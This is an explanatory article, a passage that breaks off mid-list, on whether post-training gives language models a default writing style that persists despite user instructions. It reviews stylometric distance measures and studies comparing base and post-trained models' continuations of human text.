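# Does post-training make language models write in one default voice despite user instructions?

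## What post-training is and what the question asks

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Many readers now recognise their style, which is courteous and evenly organised, with frequent lists and often a closing offer of more help. People disagree about where this style comes from and how far a user can get rid of it.

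A user might paste five of their own emails into a chatbot and ask for a sixth in the same style. The emails are short, skip the greeting, run sentences together with commas and end with a single initial. The chatbot's draft opens with "I hope you are well", covers the subject in three paragraphs and ends with an invitation to ask questions. The content is right, but anyone who knows the user would see at once that someone else wrote it.

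In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) use almost the same request to illustrate in-context steerability, a model's ability to change what it would otherwise have written based on new information in the prompt. In the email case, the model did not change its writing, or changed it too little. We cannot tell why from the draft alone. Training may have left a habit too strong for five emails to shift, five emails may be too few to learn from, or the developer may have discouraged the imitation of real people.

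### From base model to assistant

Developers build these models in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they run the model over a very large body of text, mostly web pages, and adjust its weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next word. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained specifically to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how a base model and a post-trained model respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then rambles about an executive order, an internet gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, the post-trained model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

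Post-training is all the training after pretraining that turns a base model into an assistant. Much later work adapts a method from OpenAI, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They began with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT. Hired labellers wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers continued next-word training on a set of about 13,000 prompts with answers. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) explain in *Position* that this differs from pretraining in its format. Special markers separate the user's request from the assistant's answer, and the model is trained to predict only the words of the answer. The text after the assistant's marker is always a successful answer, so the model learns to write one there.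 It also picks up the phrasing of whoever wrote the answers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) came next. Labellers ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which output they would prefer. The language model then answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The labellers preferred the results by a wide margin. They even preferred the outputs of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger. But Ouyang and colleagues employed only 40 contractors, and they acknowledge that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of those contractors and the researchers, not to human values at large.

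*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a simpler method with the same goal as RLHF. The developer takes pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and trains the language model directly to favour the preferred one, without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference optimization, and both can make a model almost always produce the kind of answer that the ratings only slightly favoured. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

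Instruction tuning trains a model word by word on particular examples, whereas preference optimization uses judgments of whole answers, including their tone and layout. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of tastes that are hard to quantify. An early measurement also suggested that post-training mostly changes style. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared each token in a post-trained Llama 2 model's answers with what the base model would have written at that point. The base model's first choice was the same 77.7% of the time, and the actual token was among its top three 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly words such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember". These figures probably overstate the agreement, because the base model was given the assistant's answer up to each token and was therefore continuing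 assistant prose. Consistent with this, the differences were largest near the beginning of the answers. Lambert rejects the further inference that post-training is superficial, because reinforcement learning can also teach a base model to reason at length.

### Three complaints in one

People who say that chatbots all sound the same may mean that the model has a strong default voice, a style it writes in when the prompt does not specify one. Such a model writes four courteous paragraphs every time it is asked for a note to a landlord about a broken boiler, but writes two blunt lines if the user asks for them. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives a parallel example that is not about style: an assistant may suggest recipes with animal products by default, as long as it switches when it learns that the user is vegan.

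A more serious complaint is that the model cannot leave its default when asked. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that is told to play a six-year-old child but, when asked for the melting point of iron, answers 1,538 degrees Celsius.

The remaining complaint is that different people's texts become too similar. If a hundred applicants ask a chatbot for a covering letter, each might be content with the result, but the employer receives a hundred letters that could have come from one person. Researchers call this loss of variety homogenization, and it can be seen only by comparing texts.

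Any of these can hold without the others. The landlord's tenant has a model with a strong default and full steerability, and if most users ask for their own style, their texts stay varied. Another model might write emails that range at random from breezy to stiff, whatever samples it receives. It has no strong default and its users' texts do not converge, but no user can get an email that sounds like their own. Homogenization can also occur without a strong default or lost steerability. If all hundred applicants request "professional but warm", a model that follows instructions perfectly will write a hundred similar letters because the requests were similar.

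### The argument about user intent

The charge that post-training gets in the way of what users want rests on four premises:

1. Post-trained models share a recognisable style.
2. Post-training produces that style; pretraining and the wording of the prompt do not.
3. The style persists when the user asks for something else.
4. Missing information, a faulty measure or a deliberate refusal does not explain its persistence.

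Therefore, learned defaults override user intent.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on open-ended questions from which any instructions about style had been removed. Its similarity score is 1 when answers from two different models are as alike as two answers from the same model, and 0 when they are no more alike than randomly paired answers. The score was 0.70 for the mix of function words (words like "the" and "of"), but only 0.12 for how answers open and 0.10 for how they close. The claim that all chatbots share a single voice is therefore too strong. The argument doesn't depend on that claim, because the email user is no better off if the voice that displaces theirs belongs to only one company's model.

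Some of the style attributed to post-training may predate it. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compares 13 models with human text on 24 features of style, and every model, including the base models, differs from human usage on at least 15. The sizes of these differences need careful reading because the study reports them as ratios, which become very large when a feature is rare in human writing. For example, one small post-trained model uses headers over 200,000% more often than people do.

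A default voice can persist to different degrees. For example, a draft can move halfway towards the style of the user's emails and still sound like an assistant. It would be wrong to report this either as following the instructions or as no effect, because the default is weaker but still present.

Most of the difficulty is in the last premise. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested something very close to the opening case. They gave six models, including GPT-4o, five texts by one writer and a summary of what the new text should contain. Some of the writers were employees of the energy company Enron whose real emails are public. A classifier trained to judge whether two texts have the same author, a method called authorship verification, matched about 96% of the generated emails to the real author's version. But GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written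 text, classified only 17% of GPT-4o's emails as human, and 54% of those from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The verifier's results suggest that the models imitate people's emails very well, while the detector's suggest that they mostly still sound like machines. Both could be true, since an email could carry some of the person's habits along with the model's own. But the verifier also accepted about 85% of emails from models that had seen no samples, so its results must depend on much more than imitated style, probably including the shared content. The detector may also be biased, since Wang and colleagues suspect that it is tuned to OpenAI's models. Neither instrument is enough on its own to show how well the models imitate people.

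Refusal also needs separate treatment. Dierking and colleagues distinguish a "can't" failure, in which the model does not identify which response fits the request, from a "won't" failure, in which it identifies the fitting response but gives another. If a developer has trained a model not to impersonate private individuals, a bland email in reply to a request to write as one is the result of that policy, and the remedy is to persuade the developer to change it.

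This argument by elimination leaves out the possibility that the model was never able to write like the user, before or after post-training. In that case, no default voice has overridden the user's instructions.

### A test with four conditions

To rule out that possibility, a study must compare a base model with the post-trained model made from it, each with and without the style request. *More Than Just Style* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for personality, testing models before and after training on a set of preferences, with and without a personality prompt. In the email case, a style distance would measure how differently two texts are written, with content held as constant as possible. Suppose the distance between two of the user's own emails is about 0.25. The invented figures below give the distance between a model's draft and the user's emails.

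| | No style request | Five emails supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Post-trained model, steerability intact | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Post-trained model, steerability lost | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The two post-trained models look identical when there is no request. Only the right-hand column distinguishes a strong default from a lost ability, and only the top row shows that the base model had the ability before post-training. If the base model had stayed at 0.60 when given the emails, the 0.70 at the bottom would mean only that post-training had failed to teach imitation.

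It is hard to get a meaningful number for the base model when it is given a request. Lin and colleagues report that base models respond to instructions by repeating the question, inventing further questions or adding loosely related context. Chan and colleagues argue that a base model's output does not count as a genuine attempt at the task, because a wrong answer may reproduce a textbook passage on common mistakes. They study reasoning, but the point also applies to style. If asked for a sixth email, a base model might produce the recipient's reply, and the distance between that reply and the user's emails would not show whether the model could have imitated them.

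Giving both models the same chat prompt does not work either. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), a small Qwen base model responded to chat-formatted prompts with gibberish because it had never learned the format's special markers. The usual remedy is to put a few worked examples in the prompt. Lin and colleagues got base models to answer well with three examples and a general instruction, but they had written the examples in the assistant manner, with an affirming start, a detailed list and an engaging summary. That is harmless in a study of helpfulness, but in a study of style the prompt itself introduces the style being studied. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) also treats a direct comparison as unfair, because the base model gets only a handful of examples, while the post-trained model has trained on a great many.

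Imitation from samples avoids some of this, because a base model can continue a text made up of five emails and the start of a sixth. A request such as "be more curt" has no equally natural form as a text to continue. In part of their work, Sorensen and colleagues measure how much probability a model gives to the text that actually came next, without having it generate anything. Post-trained models usually did worse than their base models on this measure.

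Other researchers have both models continue a passage by a human writer. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) use matched openings and keep only continuations within 20% of the human text's length. This compares the models' default styles fairly, but it doesn't test how they respond to a style request.

Even in this comparison, a difference in prompts can be mistaken for an effect of post-training. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had versions of the open model OLMo 32B continue published short stories. The base model received only the story, while the post-trained versions also received an instruction to continue it. Li and colleagues then also gave the base model the instruction, in plain text. On stories from *The New Yorker*, the variety of style across its continuations fell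 from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70 times, compared with 0.34 to 0.37 times for the final post-trained versions. Much of the apparent effect of post-training on these continuations therefore came from the prompt, though a real gap remained. On two collections of amateur and workshop fiction, the added instruction made almost no difference.

A base model may already have seen assistant-style text before post-training begins. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two small models that differ only in whether 7% of the data late in pretraining consisted of instructions and answers. Adding this data raised the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by about 7 points, and a developer who does this will still call the result a base model. Recent pretraining data may also contain text written by other chatbots. For that reason, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*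 (2025) treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as a less contaminated base model than Llama or Mistral. If a base model has already absorbed some assistant prose, comparing it with its post-trained version will make post-training look less influential than it is.

Many base models are also unavailable. *Olmo 3* (2025) comes with checkpoints from every stage of training, which is why the OLMo family appears so often in this research, but Qwen 3 32B, one of its comparison models, has no public base version. The full test is possible only when a developer publishes both the base and post-trained models, which may well not be true of the chatbot that received the five emails.

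## How writing style is measured as a distance

The four-condition test requires measuring how differently two texts are written. Researchers turn each text into a list of measurements and calculate the distance between the two lists. The measurements may be counts of common words or grammatical features, or the output of a neural network trained on the writing of many people.

### Burrows's Delta

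Small, frequent words such as "the", "and" and "but" are surprisingly good for identifying authors. Unlike "boiler", which appears mostly in writing about boilers, they appear in writing on any subject. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that such words carry little meaning and authors use them unconsciously. For example, a person who joins clauses with commas where others write "and" will have a low rate of "and", probably without knowing it. Roughly one English word in twenty is "the", so a few pages are enough for a fair estimate of how often someone uses it.

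Burrows (2002), in *'Delta'*, built a measure of stylistic difference on these habits. It originally used the 150 most frequent words in a collection of texts, according to *More than Word Frequencies* (2012), and later researchers have mostly chosen between 50 and 500. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each word, find its frequency in each text as a percentage of all the words there.
2. Convert each percentage to a z-score. Subtract the word's average frequency across a reference collection, then divide by its standard deviation, which is a measure of how much the frequency usually varies from text to text.
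3. For each word, take the difference between the two texts' z-scores and ignore the sign. Delta is the mean of these differences.

In symbols, for texts A and B and a list of n words, Δ(A, B) = (1/n) Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|.

The example below is again about the user who wanted a sixth email. It uses only three words, and the figures are invented. Each of the last three rows pools many emails, and the z-scores are in brackets.

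| | the | and | but |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average in the reference collection | 5.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| User's own emails | 4.0% (−1) | 2.0% (−1) | 0.9% (+2) |
| Model's default emails | 6.0% (+1) | 3.5% (+2) | 0.3% (−1) |
| Model's imitations | 5.0% (0) | 3.0% (+1) | 0.7% (+1) |

The default emails differ from the user's by 2, 3 and 3 standard deviations, so Delta is 8/3, or 2.67. The imitations differ by 1, 2 and 1, so Delta is 4/3, or 1.33, which means that supplying the samples halved the distance.

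The z-scores keep the most common words from dominating the distance. The gap between the user and the default is 2.0 percentage points for "the" and only 0.6 for "but". However, people vary much less in their use of "but", so its gap counts for more in Delta. Each word's average cancels out because both z-scores subtract it, and *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (2026) uses this to simplify the calculation. The standard deviations don't cancel, so the result depends on which texts the researcher puts in the reference collection.

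To settle a disputed authorship, a researcher calculates Delta between the disputed text and each candidate's known writing, then picks the candidate with the smallest value. The size of Delta has no fixed meaning. In *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts*, the values rose as more words were included in the calculation, so a Delta from 150 words can't be compared with one from 500. Researchers also exclude some words. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) leaves out words that appear in too few of the texts, as well as pronouns. A first-person novel uses "I" often whoever wrote it, so pronouns can be weak evidence of authorship.

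### Biber's dimensions

Delta measures the size of a difference but doesn't describe it. Multidimensional analysis, which the linguist Douglas Biber introduced in 1988, can provide a description. Biber counted 67 grammatical and lexical features in texts from 23 registers, which are varieties of language used in particular situations, such as conversation or news reporting. Some features rise and fall together. For example, texts with many contractions tend to have many present-tense verbs and many uses of "I" and "you", but fewer nouns, long words and adjectives before nouns. Biber derived six dimensions from such patterns, and the one in this example runs from "involved" to "informational".

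One of Biber's dimensions of style runs from involved to informational. "Can't make it, boiler's gone again" is involved, while "Owing to a further malfunction of the heating system, attendance will not be possible" reports the same facts in an informational style. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* that a program places a text on a dimension by counting its linguistic features and adding up the counts using Biber's published weights. They compared seven post-trained models with human writing and speech. In the register of spoken conversation, every model's language was less involved than people's.

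If people's writing ranges from very involved to very informational and a model always writes in the middle, the two can have the same average even though the model's writing varies much less. Nieth and colleagues therefore compared the full distribution of the 67 counts across hundreds of texts, using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero only when two distributions are identical. They also calculated it between separate samples of human texts to see how large it gets by chance. In all five registers they tested, every model was further from the human texts than the human samples were from each other.

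### Authorship embeddings

Burrows and Biber decided in advance what to count, whereas an authorship embedding uses features learned by a neural network. In *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021) trained a network, now known as LUAR, that turns one or more texts by an author into a list of 512 numbers. They trained it on batches of 256 small collections of texts, two by each of 128 authors. For each collection, training adjusted the network's weights to make the other collection by the same author more similar to it and the remaining 254 less similar. This method, called contrastive training, requires only a record of who wrote what, not labels for formality or sentence length. The researchers trained versions on Amazon reviews, fan fiction and the Reddit comments of a million people, and the Reddit version transferred best to other kinds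 of text.

The usual distance between two such lists, a and b, is the cosine distance, 1 − (a · b)/(|a||b|). If each list is an arrow in a space with 512 dimensions, this distance depends only on the angle between the arrows. It is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

A network can do well in this training without learning anything about style, because each person tends to write about the same topics. Someone who posts only about cycling, for example, is easy to recognise by topic alone. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) acknowledges that nothing guarantees the network will learn only style, and that completely separating style from topic may be impossible.

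In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) tried to stop a style embedding from relying on topic. They trained it on triples of Reddit posts, two by one author and a third by a different author. The third post came from the same conversation as one of the other two, which made topic a poor guide to authorship. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random pair by one author scores as more similar than a random pair by two authors, where 0.5 is chance. An embedding trained without the same-conversation control scored 0.79 on random pairs but only 0.58 when the different-author pairs came from the same conversation, so most of its apparent skill came from topic. With the control, the scores were 0.71 and 0.69.

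Because even two people in one conversation may be talking about different things, *StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write pairs of sentences that had nearly the same meaning but differed in one of 40 features, such as active voice, contractions or emojis. In one training triple, the model had to place an active sentence about a leather bag closer to an active sentence about tropical diseases than to a passive version of the sentence about the bag. The final embedding was trained half on these synthetic triples and half on the Reddit triples of Wegmann and colleagues.

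None of these distances has a natural cut-off below which two texts count as one person's, so researchers have to find one using pairs of human-written texts. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, used two reviews by each of 2,144 Amazon customers. Under LUAR, reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average and reviews by different people 0.371, and a threshold of 0.265 best separated the two groups. The best threshold for the Wegmann embedding was 0.121, so a distance of 0.2 suggests one author under LUAR but two under Wegmann. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) instead uses the median distance in its training data. That rule labels about half of the training pairs as same-author, which makes sense only if about half of them are.

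### What the embeddings respond to

Researchers can't tell what a list of 512 numbers represents by looking at it, so they have to test it. Wegmann and colleagues used their embedding to sort about 15,000 posts into clusters, then looked for what the posts in each cluster had in common. In one cluster, 97% of the posts had no final punctuation, compared with 37% elsewhere. Another contained two-thirds of the posts with "i" in place of "I", and another was distinguished by whether its apostrophes were curly or straight. They expect the embedding to capture subtler patterns too, since these are the easiest to spot by hand. Still, such details alone could raise or lower an imitation's score. A chatbot that copied someone's style perfectly except for using curly apostrophes might score worse than one that only left out the full stops.

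A harder test sets style against content. For example, it checks whether an embedding places "hey, boiler's dead again" closer to "ugh, train's late", which shares its style, or to "The boiler has once more ceased to function", which shares its content. Random guessing would pick the style match half the time. Patel and colleagues report that LUAR picked it 3% of the time, the Wegmann embedding 22% and StyleDistance 29%, so even embeddings designed to ignore content usually matched by content. LUAR does capture style, matching formal sentences with formal ones 80% of the time when content could not help, but its distances mostly reflect content when the two conflict.

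*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), the largest comparison so far, tested 40 ways of representing text on 96 datasets and found that none was best overall. In tests of whether two passages had the same author, LUAR scored 87 out of 100 and the Wegmann embedding 79 when topic could help, but they fell to 61 and 66 when it couldn't. Guessing would score 50. StyleDistance was the least sensitive to content, but it had trained on some of the test data, and its lead over the Wegmann embedding shrank to about two points without those datasets. Simple counts of function words scored 43 at finding an author's other texts in a large pool, compared with 76 for LUAR, but it is easier to see what they measure.

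Some evidence suggests that the different methods capture related things. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) compares six style embeddings, including LUAR and a neural version of Biber's features, and finds that their variation is distributed in very similar ways. This evidence is limited, because two embeddings could spread their variation over a similar number of directions even if those directions represent different things.

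Kim and Jurgens (2026), in *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts*, tested where known styles fall in an embedding. They had three models answer questions from public forums under instructions such as "use short, punchy words", and plotted the answers on a map. The models' default answers lay close to the ones they wrote under "use professional language only", while human answers lay near the short, punchy ones. Most readers would expect this of a chatbot, which suggests that the embedding captures real differences in style. But the human answers came from Reddit, Yahoo Answers and Stack Exchange, where people write casually, so business letters written by people might have landed next to the models' answers.

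### Attribution, verification, detection and judging

Researchers use these distances, and sometimes other instruments, to answer several different questions about a model's text.

| Method | Question it answers | What would count as success for the sixth email |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | Which of these candidates wrote it? | The user is the closest candidate |
| Authorship verification | Did the same person write both texts? | The distance to the user's emails is below the threshold |
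| AI-text detection | Did a machine write it? | The detector classifies it as human |
| A language model as judge | Which text seems to another model to be the better match? | The judge prefers it or rates it highly |

Attribution is the easiest test to pass by accident because it always picks the nearest candidate. If the user's colleagues all write long formal emails, it will attribute a mildly casual draft to the user even if the draft sounds nothing like the user. Verification avoids this problem, but its result depends heavily on the threshold. A detector doesn't use the user's emails at all, so a draft could pass as human without sounding like the user.

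A judge can consider anything in the text, but nobody can be sure what it based its decision on. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) compares GPT-4o, acting as a judge, with the Wegmann embedding. Each received a 500-word passage and two continuations, the real one and one by a language model, and had to pick the real one. When GPT-4o had also written the false continuation, the embedding was right 82% of the time overall and the judge 68%. The judge did better on fiction, where it was right 96% of the time and the embedding 70%. On podcast transcripts, the embedding was right every time and the judge only 33% of the time, so the judge usually mistook its own continuation for the human one. A plausible reason is that the embedding is sensitive to punctuation, and models tidy up the messy punctuation found in transcripts.

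A strong language model is not necessarily a good judge of authorship. In a small test that Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti ran for STEB, LUAR ranked the right author first 83% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2. *PersonalBench* (2026) also reports that LUAR and a judge give different results about which method of personalisation works, so an improvement according to a judge is a separate finding from an improvement in style distance.

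### What can distort a distance

Topic is the most serious problem, since a draft about the user's boiler will look more like the user's other emails about the boiler. Measuring only function words reduces the problem, but Wegmann and colleagues cite evidence that even these words depend somewhat on content. Another remedy is to mask the topic words before measuring, as *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* does with LUAR.

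The better remedy is to design the experiment so that the subject stays the same. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) starts from 96 texts that all tell the same story of a bus journey and has models rewrite each one in the styles of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar, so differences among the rewritings cannot come from the choice of story. The original novels also form separate groups, but they differ in subject as well as style, so their separation is harder to interpret. The email user can apply the same method by asking for the default draft and the imitation on the same subject. Topic then affects both drafts' distances to the user's emails in much the same way, and most of the difference between the two distances is due to style.

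**Length** matters because a short text contains few examples of any stylistic feature. A 100-word email contains "but" 0.5 times on average, so any single email must fall above or below the average. In the worked example, the z-score is −2.5 with no "but" and +2.5 with one. That single word can change Delta by as much as 1.67, more than the whole improvement from the imitation. Embeddings are also less accurate with less text. In *PersonalBench*, LUAR's AUC at telling bloggers apart was 0.76 with a single post and 0.96 with five posts pooled. Nieth and colleagues treat 400 tokens as the minimum for Biber's features, far more than most emails contain.

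Differences in **genre** can be larger than differences between people. The same person writes differently to a landlord and to a sister, so a good letter to the landlord should be some distance from samples of messages to the sister. An embedding model's accuracy also depends on the genre it was trained on. When Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues looked for an author's other texts in a large pool of Reddit comments, the version trained on Reddit ranked the right author in its top eight 66% of the time, compared with 24% for the version trained on Amazon reviews and 12% for the one trained on fan fiction. They concluded that such models are not universal. Genre also affects which language models write most like people. In the comparison by Nieth and colleagues, Qwen models were closest to people in conversation, fiction and news, but Apertus, an open Swiss model, was closest in academic writing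 and how-to articles.

For the same reason, a threshold set on one kind of text does not work well on another. *PersonalBench* reports an average similarity of 0.756 between blog posts by the same person, which is a distance of 0.244. The threshold of 0.265 from Amazon reviews is only slightly above that average distance, so it would probably reject many pairs of blog posts that the same person wrote.

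**A distance learned only from human text** may not be meaningful for a machine's writing. LUAR was trained to tell Reddit users apart, which did not require it to represent features that all chatbots share and people rarely use. *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (2026) cites work in which features learned from human authors also helped to separate machine text from human text, so such embeddings capture some of the difference, though not especially well. On STEB's standard datasets for AI-text detection, the best of the 40 representations scored 36 out of 100, and LUAR scored less than 30.

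A scale based on human writing does not always fit a model's output. In *PersonalBench*, personalised drafts were less similar to the target author than a random other blogger was. A score beyond the human range shows that the drafts are unlike the author's writing, but not how unlike, because the scale was not calibrated for that. StyleDistance has a different problem, which is that GPT-4 wrote all the sentences in its synthetic triples. Any habits GPT-4 cannot avoid therefore appear on both sides of those comparisons, and training may teach the embedding to ignore them. The Reddit half of the training data may offset this, since StyleDistance did about as well as LUAR at standard AI-text detection.

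### Distance to the user and distance to the default

Even a perfect measure would give a misleading answer if researchers compared the imitation with only one thing. Suppose another model receives the same emails, notices that they are terse, and starts dropping articles. Its rate of "the" falls from 6.0% to 2.0%, a z-score of −3, while "and" and "but" stay where they were. The user's rate is 4.0%, so the model has overshot by as much as the default fell short. The invented figures now give these values of Delta:

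| | Distance to the user's emails | Distance to the default |
|---|---|---|
| Default emails | 2.67 | 0 |
| First model's imitations | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Emails with dropped articles | 2.67 | 1.33 |

Judged only by distance to the default, the two attempts are equally successful. Distance to the user shows that dropping articles brought the emails no closer to the user's style. But that measure is also misleading on its own, because the default emails and the emails with dropped articles both score 2.67. A researcher who saw only that score might conclude that the model had kept its default voice despite the user's samples. In fact, the model had left its default but changed in the wrong direction, so the problem was poor imitation rather than a default style too strong to change.

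Under Delta, a detour cannot be shorter than the direct route, so a text's distance from the default and its distance from the user must add up to at least 2.67, the distance from the default to the user. For the first model's imitations, the two distances add up to exactly 2.67, so all the movement was towards the user. For the emails with dropped articles, they add up to 4.00. Cosine distance does not strictly obey this rule, but both distances are just as necessary there. With 150 words or 512 numbers instead of three, a text can move away from the default in many more ways without getting closer to any particular person.

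*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) measured how close edited AI drafts were to the editor's own writing and to the model's. Each of 81 participants wrote two personal texts, such as wedding vows or an apology, without help, and edited four drafts by OpenAI's o4-mini until they sounded right. By LUAR's measure, editing made the drafts more like the participant's unaided writing, by about 0.55 standard deviations, and less like the model's, by about 0.41. The edited texts were still closer to the model's writing than to the participant's own. An AI detector also picked up the shift away from machine text, but it could not have shown whether the texts had moved closer to the participant's own style.

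A third useful comparison is with other people's writing. Most people write less formally than a chatbot, so any casual draft will be closer than the default to the user's emails and to nearly everyone else's. A draft has picked up something of the user's style only if it has moved closer to the user's writing than to other people's. Baumler and colleagues therefore planned to compare each edited text with other participants' unaided writing as well as the editor's own.

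## Whether post-training changes the style a model writes in by default

The argument about user intent begins with two premises, that post-trained models share a recognisable style and that post-training produces it. Testing them requires a task that both base and post-trained models can do. Most researchers give each model the opening of a human-written text and let it write the rest. The original ending serves as the human comparison.

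Continuation is a slightly odd test of a default voice, because the opening already has a voice of its own. It tests whether a model keeps that voice without being told to. A model fails, for example, if it receives the first half of one of the user's terse emails and writes the second half in courteous paragraphs. The same model might still write tersely if the user asked it to.

### Continuing the same opening

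Anand and colleagues used 500 openings, 100 each from college essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, short stories and opinion pieces. People wrote nearly all of them before ChatGPT existed. The first measure was overlap with a large collection of text from before 2023. Starting at each word of a continuation, a program finds the longest run of words that also appears verbatim in the collection. The table gives the average length of these runs in words.

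| | Person | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.2 | 8.8 | 6.3 |
| News articles | 11.7 | 7.8 | 5.3 |
| College essays | 10.7 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| Short stories | 10.3 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

The post-trained models have the lowest figure in every row, but the gaps are not entirely due to style. The collection includes the sources of several of these texts, so a person's ending can sometimes match its own copy there, which inflates the first column. Reproducing text memorised in pretraining can also inflate a base model's figure. On opinion pieces, where the collection has less from the same source, the post-trained models are only about 0.3 words below the base models.

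The AI-text detectors gave a much clearer result. Pangram, the most accurate of the seven Anand and colleagues tested, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations as machine-written and only 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. Since language models wrote both sets, the detectors must be responding to something that the post-trained models do and the base models mostly don't.

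The 9.2% detection rate is good evidence that base models lack the chatbot style, but weaker evidence that their own style is human, because companies build detectors to catch the chatbots that people use, and few people use base models. The low rate also doesn't mean that base models write well. Anand and colleagues threw out the most garbled base continuations before running the detectors, but when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged pairs of continuations, it still found the post-trained model's more fluent 94% of the time.

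The base and post-trained models also received different prompts. For a short story, the base model received a line saying that a short story followed, then roughly the first 100 tokens of a story written by a person. The post-trained model received a request to write a story on the same theme, beginning with the first 50 tokens of the original.

As a check, Anand and colleagues gave both models in each of three pairs the same plain text to continue. The detection rate was still higher for the post-trained model, by 90 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B, 51 for Llama 3.1 8B and 31 for Qwen2.5 7B. The prompt's format seems to matter a good deal for some models, but it does not explain the whole difference in any of the three pairs. The check is imperfect because post-trained models write noticeably worse when continuing plain text.

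Anand and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They averaged the difference between a post-trained model's internal activity and its base model's, then removed that one component while the post-trained model wrote. Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 points in seven of 11 models. Removing random components, which they tested in four of the models, changed the rate by less than two points. However, removing the averaged component lowered the rate by less than 10 points in OLMo-3-7B, Tulu-3-8B and the smallest Qwen2.5 model, so a single component does not account for the style in every model.

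### Which features of the writing change

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, looked for grammatical differences between human and model writing, which a detector's result does not describe. They gave six models the first 500 words of human texts and had them write about 500 more. The models included GPT-4o and both base and post-trained versions of Llama 3. The researchers then counted 66 features from Biber's list.

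The post-trained models used present participial clauses, as in "the boiler failed, leaving the flat cold", at two to five times the human rate, according to Abbas's summary of the results. They used nominalizations, which turn a verb or adjective into a noun ("the failure of the boiler"), 1.5 to 2 times as often as people. Both features pack more information into a sentence. Reinhart and colleagues report that the Llama base models stayed closer to the human rates. The post-trained models' dense, rather academic style also appeared when the opening came from fiction or a television script, according to *LLM style*, a page of notes on this research. The models were therefore not simply fitting their style to the kind of document.

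Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) tested more models with a similar method in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*. They used the first 500 words of each of 500 British English texts, drawn from many genres, as prompts and kept the remaining 1,500 or so for comparison. The base models received only the 500 words. The post-trained models also received an instruction to continue in the same manner and style, because they tended to summarise or analyse the text instead of continuing it. This instruction gave them an advantage over the base models, so any extra drift in their style is harder to attribute to the prompt.

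In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, the same researchers measured the drift. They placed each continuation on Biber's six dimensions and subtracted its position from that of the human ending. Since people's style also drifts within a text, they divided the average difference by a measure of how much the two halves of the human texts differed. For example, the second halves were on average 1.5 points more informational than the first halves, so a model should not be penalized for a shift of that size.

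Most models shifted toward a more informational, less involved style and replaced references that depend on the situation ("he's coming back later") with explicit ones ("the engineer will return on Thursday afternoon"). The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human endings, with an overall drift about as large as the difference between the two halves of the human texts. An older base model, davinci-002, also did well, especially on explicit reference, where most others failed.

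The comparison between base and post-trained models was less tidy than this ranking suggests:

- On three of the six dimensions, davinci-002 still differed significantly from the human endings.
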